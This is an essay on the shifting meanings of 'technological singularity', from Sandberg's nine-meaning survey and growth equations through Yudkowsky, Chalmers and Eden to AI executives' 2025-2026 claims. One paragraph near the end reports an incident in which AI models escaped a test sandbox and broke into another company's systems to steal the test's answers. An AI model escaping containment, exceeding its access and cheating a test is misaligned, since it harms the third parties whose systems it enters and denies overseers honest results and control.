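In 2010 Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, complained in *An overview of models of technological singularity* that the term had acquired "an unfortunately large number of meanings", several of them in Vinge's 1993 essay alone. He was particularly bothered by critics who assumed that a technological singularity must involve a mathematical one and could therefore be ignored as physically impossible. He listed the meanings he had found in the literature, with some of the people who held them.

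| | Meaning | What happens | Proponents he names |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster, and the economy and society change with it | Ray Kurzweil, John Smart |
| B | Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds up the development of more technology | Gary William Flake |
| C | Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop | I. J. Good, Eliezer Yudkowsky |
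| D | Emergence of superintelligence | A superintelligence comes into existence | The Singularity Institute |
| E | Prediction horizon | Rapid change or superhuman minds make the future impossible to predict | Vernor Vinge |
| F | Phase transition | Life or society shifts to a new form of organisation | Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, Valentin Turchin, Francis Heylighen |
| G | Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection raises both payoffs and instability, until a crisis | Didier Sornette, Geoffrey West |
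| H | Inflexion point | Growth follows an S-shaped curve and passes from speeding up to slowing down | The Extropians' FAQ, Theodore Modis |
| I | Infinite progress | Progress in some field becomes infinitely fast at a finite date | Few if any, with the possible exception of Frank Tipler's Omega Point |

Sandberg put Yudkowsky under C and Yudkowsky's employer, the institute, under D, which matches what they had written. Yudkowsky had defined the singularity by feedback in 1998 and sided with Good in 2007, while the institute's definition required only that someone create a smarter mind. Sandberg quoted that definition from the institute's website, in the familiar "smarter-than-human" wording, so the institute was using those words by 2010 at the latest. Sandberg (2011) repeated the list in *Models of a Singularity (extended abstract)* but gave D no proponent.

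Sandberg did not say which meaning he preferred. B is closest to the process he had favoured in 1998, in which technology, knowledge and human development reinforce one another. Two of his three earlier varieties reappear as E and H. The Transcension falls mostly under F, which includes posthumans or artificial minds succeeding humanity as one of several examples.

He added that any of these singularities might be local, where one small group takes off, or global, where the whole economy does. It might also be fast or slow. In 1999 he had argued for a Swell over a Spike, but here he did not take a side.

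Sandberg saw three main groupings in the list: accelerating change, the prediction horizon, and an intelligence explosion leading to superintelligence. He credited Bostrom's 1998 commentary with noting them first and cited Yudkowsky's essay as a later discussion. Bostrom's components match these groupings only loosely, because his second was the creation of superintelligence and did not include a feedback loop.

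### The growth equation

Five of the nine meanings involve growth in technology or intelligence, at least in part, and most of Sandberg's paper is about how to model it. The equation that ties his models together comes from the economists Hendrik Hakenes and Andreas Irmen:

X′ = gX^φ

X is the amount of knowledge, X′ is the rate at which it grows, and g is a positive constant. The exponent φ measures how strongly existing knowledge helps to produce more. Doubling the knowledge doubles the rate at which it grows if φ is 1, and more than doubles that rate if φ is above 1. Economists call the second case increasing returns.

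Let X start at 1 and let g be 0.02 a year. With φ = 1 the solution is e^(0.02t), ordinary exponential growth that doubles every 35 years or so. For any other φ it is

X = (1 − (φ − 1)gt)^(−1/(φ − 1)).

With φ = 1.5, this becomes 1/(1 − t/100)², which reaches infinity after 100 years, while with φ = 0.5 it becomes (1 + t/100)², which keeps growing but never reaches infinity.

| Years | φ = 0.5 | φ = 1 | φ = 1.5 |
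| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | 1.44 | 1.49 | 1.56 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4 |
| 90 | 3.61 | 6.05 | 100 |
| 99 | 3.96 | 7.24 | 10,000 |
| 100 | 4 | 7.39 | infinite |

After 20 years the last two columns differ by less than 5%, so choosing between them would require very good real-world data. Most of the growth in the last column comes in the final decade.

Sandberg said his most solid finding was that even small increasing returns can produce radical growth. The equation supports this, but the growth may take a long time to become radical. With φ = 1.1, X becomes infinite only after 500 years, and after the first century it is just 26% above the exponential curve.

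Sandberg's best-known example of why φ might be above 1 is a model by the economist Michael Kremer, in which more people have more ideas and better technology feeds more people. If technology improves in proportion to both the population and existing technology, and people multiply until they are back at subsistence level, population grows in proportion to its own square, which is the growth equation with φ = 2. The Extropians' FAQ describes the same loop, and its argument would also lead to an infinity if it didn't include physical limits.

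In Kurzweil's model, knowledge grows in proportion to existing knowledge multiplied by the available computing resources, which grow exponentially on their own. Knowledge therefore grows double-exponentially, which is extremely fast, but it never becomes infinite at a finite time, as it would in a finite-time singularity. Sandberg could not see why the resources should grow independently of knowledge. If new knowledge also enlarged the economy that pays for the computers, Kurzweil's equations would have a finite-time singularity too.

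The historical data do not show which curve is right. Modis listed turning points in the history of the universe and used them to estimate how complexity had grown. He found that an S-shaped curve fitted best, with the present about halfway along it. Kurzweil replotted the same data and concluded that progress was doubling every decade. Like the Extropians' FAQ, Sandberg warned that such lists favour recent events. He added that people who believe in a certain kind of singularity tend to fit models that contain it.

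### What an infinity in the equation means

Hakenes and Irmen thought that an equation with an infinity in it must be wrong. They required that in a plausible account, knowledge never become infinite at a finite date, which excludes φ above 1, and never start from nothing at a finite date in the past, which excludes φ below 1. In the example with φ = 0.5, X was zero exactly 100 years before the start. Only exponential growth (φ = 1) meets both conditions.

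Sandberg rejected the assumption behind this, that a simplified model of a complicated process has to hold for all time. Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity also contain infinities, but physicists keep using both and take the infinities as a sign that the theory no longer applies at that point. He quoted the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who hold that singularities never occur in reality but "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime". On this reading, the example with φ = 1.5 implies that if growth has followed the curve so far, something the equation leaves out must take over before year 100, when the curve reaches infinite knowledge.

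World population provides a test. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026), Li, Gao and colleagues recall that in 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two co-authors fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of population figures. The curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Writing a month before that date, Li and colleagues pointed out that the population was still finite. Sandberg noted that population had stopped following the curve by about 1970, which Heylighen attributed to people having fewer children and investing more in each.

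The regime did change before the infinity, as Sandberg would expect. But it changed more than fifty years before, and because of family size, which nobody could have predicted from the hyperbola. An infinity in a growth model gives a latest date for the change but doesn't show what the change will be. Sandberg's reading answers the objection that such models are absurd, but it also makes them much less useful as forecasts.

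Economists and AI researchers now apply the same equation to AI that automates its own development. Chan and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use a version in which X is the quality of AI software and φ is about 1.39. If the first doubling took four and a half months, as Li and colleagues suppose in an illustration, X would reach infinity after 19 months. Chan and colleagues interpret this as the point where their model breaks down, as Sandberg recommended. Meaning I, which he thought almost nobody found plausible, has become a convenient technical term. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses "technological singularity" to describe equations in which the level of technology becomes infinite in finite time.

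### A singularity without acceleration

One of Sandberg's models, which he called linear takeover, needs no increasing returns. Human intelligence stays constant, while machine intelligence starts far below it, rises in a straight line, a + bt, and eventually passes it. Nothing speeds up, but a superintelligence eventually exists, so this is a singularity in senses D and F but not in sense A.

Sandberg took the idea from Yudkowsky, who used to draw a scale of intelligence in his lectures. People usually picture a line with the village idiot at one end and Einstein at the other. Yudkowsky's essay *My Childhood Role Model* argues that if the scale also includes mice and chimpanzees, the idiot and Einstein are almost at the same point, because their brains have the same design. When Yudkowsky showed this diagram at the 2006 Summit, Douglas Hofstadter told him that Einstein should be "way off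 on the right".

Suppose machines start at zero and gain one point a year, while all humans score between 50 and 52. The machines look hopeless next to any human for half a century, then pass everyone, from the idiot to Einstein, in two years. Sandberg added that people notice differences near their own level much more than differences far below it, so steady progress would look like a long standstill followed by a sudden jump.

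The suddenness depends entirely on how narrow the human range is. If humans scored between 50 and 80, the same machines would take thirty years to cross that range, and everybody would notice their progress. Yudkowsky argues that the range is narrow because all human brains are built alike. This shows that people differ little in design, but small differences in design might still produce large differences in ability, and an AI developer might need to do a lot of work to get from the bottom of the range to the top.

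Even so, linear takeover shows that the rise of superintelligence doesn't logically require accelerating progress. The participants in the 1998 discussion had found it hard to keep these two ideas apart. Linear takeover also doesn't fit neatly into any of Yudkowsky's schools. A machine that surpasses us at a steady pace fits the core claim of the Event Horizon school, but it involves no feedback loop or acceleration.

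### Sorting arguments and cataloguing uses

Yudkowsky compared what each school claimed and why, asked which claims were compatible, and discarded any meaning that had no argument behind it. Sandberg catalogued what people meant, whether or not they had a good reason, and then asked which equations would produce what they described.

Yudkowsky excluded the inflexion point as a mere definition, but Sandberg included it, wrote down the logistic equation for it, and asked what might cause growth to level off. He offered the kind of premise Yudkowsky had asked for when he considered that the universe might contain only a finite number of useful facts, which become harder to find as people use them up.

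Sandberg's method has its own weakness. Some of his nine meanings describe a trend, some an event, and one the limits of what people can know, so they are not alternatives to one another. A reader who has learned all nine still can't tell which claims are compatible. Yudkowsky's division into core and strong claims helps with that, and it can be applied to Sandberg's own views. Sandberg had long believed the core claim of Accelerating Change, that technology feeds on itself, but in 2001 he had denied the strong claim, that the result can be extrapolated.

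Sandberg ended his paper by noting that he had found plenty of models of economic and technological growth, but a "notable lack of models of how an intelligence explosion could occur". He thought this might be both the most important problem in the field and the hardest, because solving it seemed to require some understanding of superhuman minds, or at least a way to bound what they can do.

Yudkowsky agreed, and in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) he quoted this passage and set out to define the problem more exactly. He asked how much further improvement a mind gets from reinvesting each improvement in itself, and compared this to k in a nuclear reactor, the average number of neutrons each neutron produces. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1.

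The first reactor, in Chicago in 1942, had a k of 1.0006. Its output doubled every two minutes, slowly enough for Enrico Fermi to shut it down after 28 minutes. It was that slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerge with a delay. If the other neutrons alone had given a k of 1.0006, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second. How fast a feedback loop grows therefore depends on how long each cycle takes as well as on the return, and Sandberg's equation has no separate term for that time.

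Yudkowsky posed the value of k for minds as an open problem, and it remains one. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord calls Sandberg's survey excellent but finds that recent models mostly describe AI that does the same work with less computing power. Ord would call that an efficiency explosion, and writes that "actually modelling an intelligence explosion" is still to be done.

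## What became of the word after that?

By 2013, when Yudkowsky took up Sandberg's open problem, he no longer called it the problem of the singularity. Near the start of *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, he warned readers not to confuse an intelligence explosion with "a general economic or technological speedup, which is now often termed a 'Singularity.'" In 2002 he had dismissed that meaning as a mutant spinoff, but now he conceded the word to it and kept Good's phrase, "intelligence explosion," for the idea he cared about.

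He took his example of a speedup without an explosion from Hanson, who had modelled an economy in which computers run emulations of scanned human brains. Since a company could turn computers directly into skilled workers, the world economy would double within months. But nobody in the model is smarter than an existing human, so there is no intelligence explosion, however fast the economy grows.

Yudkowsky named three possible futures by the size of k, the return on reinvested intelligence:

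- In an "intelligence fizzle", the returns are too small to keep the process going. Engineers can build an AI as clever as John von Neumann, but the easy discoveries are gone, and millions of such AIs achieve only a little more than one.
- In an "intelligence combustion", the returns are just large enough. AIs gradually take over the economy's thinking, until it doubles in somewhere between a month and a year.
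- In an "intelligence explosion", the returns are large and quick. An AI rewrites its own software, or buys or steals more computing power, without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory.

Yudkowsky gave combustion a different name from the explosion, though anyone who defines "singularity" by speed would count combustion as one. He had drawn much the same line in 1998, when he reserved "singularity" for a runaway in intelligence. In 2001 he had excluded combinations of humans, but in 2013 he loosened that condition, writing of smarter-than-human "agencies" to include well-coordinated groups.

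On his personal website, Yudkowsky told visitors to "forget the word". The page is undated, but it uses the institute's new name, so this version dates from 2013 or later. He complained that the term had acquired "unsavory connotations" and that the kind of singularity he worked on had little to do with Moore's law. He then described the issue without the word, giving nearly the same definition as in 2000: technology will soon break the upper limit on intelligence that has held for tens of thousands of years.

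He also wrote that the word had "a much narrower meaning" when the institute was founded. That was true of his own use of the word, but not of its use on the Extropians list. In 2001, a year after the institute began, E. Shaun Russell complained there that the term had become slippery.

### Why did the institute change its name?

The Singularity Institute dropped the word from its name in January 2013, for reasons that had little to do with the word's meaning. MIRI (2013) said that Singularity University had acquired the Singularity Summit the month before, and that the institute had agreed to change its name to avoid confusion between the two organisations. Its market research then pointed to a very general name. Researchers said they could feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan", and they warned that its activities might change. The institute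 also wanted a name that suited its growing emphasis on technical research.

The institute kept its old definition of the singularity. The announcement repeats its mission, to ensure that "the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence benefits society", which contains that definition almost word for word. Still, the institute had to distinguish itself from a university only because the word had become so popular.

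AI alignment researchers, who study how to make AI pursue the goals people intend, now mostly use other terms. AISafety.info, a website for newcomers to the subject, published an article on the Effective Altruism Forum that describes "singularity" as inconsistently used and "no longer in much use by the AI alignment community". Researchers instead use "intelligence explosion" for Good's loop and "takeoff" for the transition to superintelligence, which may be hard or soft, fast or slow, continuous or discontinuous. "FOOM" is roughly a synonym for "hard takeoff".

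Separate terms let people state views that were awkward to express with the old word. According to the article, Yudkowsky now thinks human developers may make sufficiently large leaps in AI by ordinary means before any AI starts improving itself. That would be a hard takeoff without an intelligence explosion. Under his 1998 definition, which required runaway feedback, it would not have been a singularity.

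The new terms are also confusing. The AI researcher Paul Christiano predicts a "slow takeoff", by which he means continuous change that ends in hyperbolic growth, and he considers an intelligence explosion very likely. His slow takeoff therefore includes a finite-time singularity.

AISafety.info gives no figures for how rarely researchers use "singularity", and the word still appears even in Yudkowsky's own circle. LessWrong, the forum he founded, has a wiki entry that gives it "a number of different meanings", from rapid change to the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. According to the entry, the site mostly concentrates on the intelligence explosion.

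### Two academic definitions

While Yudkowsky was moving towards Good's phrase, "intelligence explosion", Chalmers brought "singularity" into academic philosophy and treated the two terms as equivalent. In his 2010 paper *The Singularity*, he distinguished three senses of the word. In the loose sense, ever faster technological change leads to unpredictable consequences. In the very strict sense, speed and intelligence go to infinity. In the moderate sense, which Chalmers adopted and called the core one, an intelligence explosion happens through Good's mechanism, whether or not the machines also get faster or anything becomes infinite.

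To make the argument precise, he defined AI+ as an artificial intelligence more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++, or superintelligence, as one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He argued that human-level AI will arrive before long, AI+ soon after that, and AI++ soon after AI+. A disaster, a lack of motivation or deliberate prevention might stop any of these steps.

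An AI slightly smarter than us that nobody could improve on would be AI+ but would never lead to AI++. It would satisfy the Singularity Institute's definition but not Chalmers's, which is closer to what Yudkowsky had required in 1998. But Chalmers allowed "soon after" to mean within decades, so his singularity could be quite slow.

Amnon Eden, a computer scientist, tried to find what the different accounts had in common. He admitted that they conflict, and that this had led people to doubt whether the term means anything. But Eden (2016), in *The Technological Singularity*, claimed that all careful accounts of a singularity expected by the middle of this century share three characteristics:

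- Superintelligence: minds, whether artificial or posthuman, so far beyond ours that IQ tests stop measuring anything useful.
- Acceleration: faster and faster growth in some quantity, such as intelligence, economic output or computing power per dollar.
- Discontinuity: a turning point in history, lasting anywhere from hours to decades, beyond which we cannot understand or foresee events.

These are nearly the three ideas that Bostrom had separated in 1998, and Eden put all of them into the definition. But Vinge, who popularised the word, had called very fast progress only a plausible side effect, so Eden's claim does not fit even his account. It doesn't fit Sandberg's survey either. The Extropians' inflexion point needs no superintelligence, and in linear takeover machines overtake us without acceleration. Eden could reply that these accounts are not careful, but then the claim would depend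 mostly on what counts as careful.

His third characteristic also combines a break in events with a failure of foresight, though either can occur without the other. He illustrated it with Sandberg's 2014 remark that "a tiny increment in problem-solving ability and group coordination" was why humans left the other apes behind. The remark supports the idea of a break in events, since it concerns how much a small improvement can change. It also fits Sandberg's 1998 view that better collective intelligence would be enough for a singularity.

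### "We are now, like, in the singularity"

People outside these specialist circles kept using the word, and in 2025 and 2026 the heads of AI companies began applying it to the present.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, opened his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* by saying that we are "past the event horizon" and that "the takeoff has started". But he described a gradual process, in which "the singularity happens bit by bit" as people get used to each new wonder and start to expect it. He attributed this process to several feedback loops: AI helps researchers build better AI, the money it earns pays for more computing infrastructure, and robots may eventually build more robots and data centres. He called the use of AI in AI research "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", but acknowledged that this was different from an AI rewriting its own code without help.

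This revives the idea of gradual acceleration, specifically the feedback process Sandberg preferred in 1998, and the difficulty of saying when such a process begins. Altman was right that exponential progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards", but it looks that way from every date, so the curve alone doesn't show that we passed a special point in 2025.

Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, ended a Google event in May 2026 by saying humanity was "at the foothills of the singularity". He told Albergotti (2026) afterwards, in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about 'singularity'*, that to him the word "means the era that we're in". That makes the singularity a stretch of time, as it was for Kurzweil and the Extropians' FAQ. But "foothills" suggests that the main part is still ahead, so it isn't clear whether Hassabis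 thought the singularity had begun or was about to.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, was more definite. He told economists and officials at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in October 2026 that "the singularity is here". In the text published in *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026), he defined it as a future in which AI systems speed up science and technology as a whole so much that humans struggle to keep up. He quoted Vinge's 1993 prediction of much more rapid progress.

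For Vinge, faster progress resulted from greater-than-human intelligence. Clark defined the singularity as the faster progress itself, as Sandberg had done in 1998. People could at least test Clark's definition, because he pointed out that research productivity has been falling for half a century. But his evidence that the singularity had begun was that AI systems had started doing science at the frontier. He told his audience to expect science as a whole to accelerate in the coming years.

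Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, avoids the word. According to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026), he prefers "the AI exponential", which retains only the idea of acceleration.

Elon Musk's use of the word comes closest to superintelligence, though he mixed several meanings. In January 2026 he said on a podcast that we had entered the singularity, which he described as an irreversible moment when AI accelerates exponentially and surpasses human intelligence (LaPresse, 2026). Electrek (2026) also quotes him calling 2026 "the year of the Singularity". In February, Ma (2026) reported that Musk saw the beginning of the singularity in a website where AI programs converse. This resembles Vinge's idea that a large network might wake up, but Vinge expected the result to be superhumanly intelligent, and conversation alone does not establish that.

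In July, Musk justified the claim by saying that AI "is already superhuman at many things". This is a much lower standard than exceeding the best humans in nearly every field. The nearest precedent is Yudkowsky's Horizon stage of 1998, which could begin with a being that was smarter than humans only in some speciality.

### One remark, several meanings

Altman returned to the subject on a podcast released on 25 July 2026, saying, "We are now, like, in the singularity". He did not define the term, and journalists explained it to their readers in different ways:

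- ABC News (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*, described a threshold at which the technology can improve itself, which is the self-improving AI of Good and Yudkowsky.
- Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, defined it as the threshold at which AI surpasses humans, much as the Singularity Institute had, but without the enhanced humans.
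- Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* calls it the threshold beyond which humans cannot predict the technology's progress. This is the prediction horizon, which the article credits to von Neumann, although Ulam's account of him says nothing about prediction.
- The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* refers to an "inflection point" at which people can no longer keep up with how quickly AI improves itself. To the Extropians, an inflexion point was where progress would start to slow down.

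Reference works leave open whether the singularity is a process or an event. Dictionary.com, as quoted in Mental Floss' *7 Books That Imagine What Happens After the Singularity*, defines it as a hypothesised "future era or event" in which rapid improvements in computer intelligence and technology sharply change human society and evolution. That definition covers both Sandberg's process and Yudkowsky's event.

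Some commentators thought the word had a correct meaning and that Altman had departed from it. Shivam wrote in *AI singularity explained* that it has had "a very specific, very old meaning", which he attributed to Good. But Good never used the word, and by 1998 the people who did use it disagreed about its meaning. Shivam also relayed comments that several researchers had made to Business Insider. One of them, Roman Yampolskiy, said, "Rapid progress is not itself the singularity", the same point Yudkowsky had made to the Extropians in 2002. Stuart Russell, another AI researcher, doubted that even Altman believed the threshold had been reached, since Altman had recently given March 2028 as the date by which AI could be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research. Russell's objection works if the singularity is the point where AI takes over its own development, but it is weaker against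 the gradual process Altman's essay describes.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained that none of the executives had said what they meant. So in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, he tried several definitions: technological growth beyond human control, a merger of humans with AI, the end of our ability to foresee the future, and Good's ultraintelligent machine. He concluded that none had been met. He rejected the growth definition because people can still switch the machines off. This addresses control but not growth, so it hardly affects Altman's gentle singularity, which is hard to refute mainly because it requires so little.

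### The event horizon and the loss of control

Altman, Musk and Clark all used a black hole's event horizon as a metaphor, but not in the way Vinge had used black holes. Vinge's 1983 comparison was about being unable to see what lies beyond, whereas Musk, LaPresse reports, meant a point of no return. Altman is unlikely to have meant a limit to foresight, since he went on to predict that people in the 2030s will still love their families, play games and swim in lakes.

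Bostrom drew on a third property of black holes in comments to Business Insider. Someone who falls into one crosses the horizon without noticing, he said, so it may be impossible to know exactly when we have crossed into the singularity. On this reading, Altman could consistently say that we have passed the event horizon and that progress follows a smooth curve. But the claim that we have passed it then becomes very hard to check, because life still seeming normal no longer counts against it. Bostrom saw only the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement.

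Other people in 2026 took the singularity to mean that humans lose control of AI, which is not one of Sandberg's nine meanings. Good had worried about keeping an ultraintelligent machine docile, and Vinge doubted that anyone could confine one, but both treated control as a question about what would follow. The new emphasis owed a lot to an incident shortly before Altman's remark, in which OpenAI's models escaped during a test from a sandbox, an isolated environment for running software, and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face to steal the test's answers.

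James Barrat, an author who has long warned about AI, told Business Insider that the break-in showed AI had "slipped from our control", and he agreed with Altman that the singularity had arrived. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, disagreed. He told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a singularity would also require AI to set its own goals and sustain itself, whereas these models were pursuing a task humans had given them, and OpenAI had been able to shut them down. Neither man's criteria included how intelligent the models were or how fast technology was advancing.

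By November 2026 the word could be a heading for almost any large question about AI. Kahn (2026), in *Welcome to the singularity*, Fortune's cover story, defined it as a turning point when AI drives change faster than humans can keep up. A companion piece, Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), offered "views on the Singularity" from six executives, researchers and philosophers. It quotes them on whether AI can be good, whether people should merge with it and whether it might be conscious. None of the six quotations contains the word "singularity".
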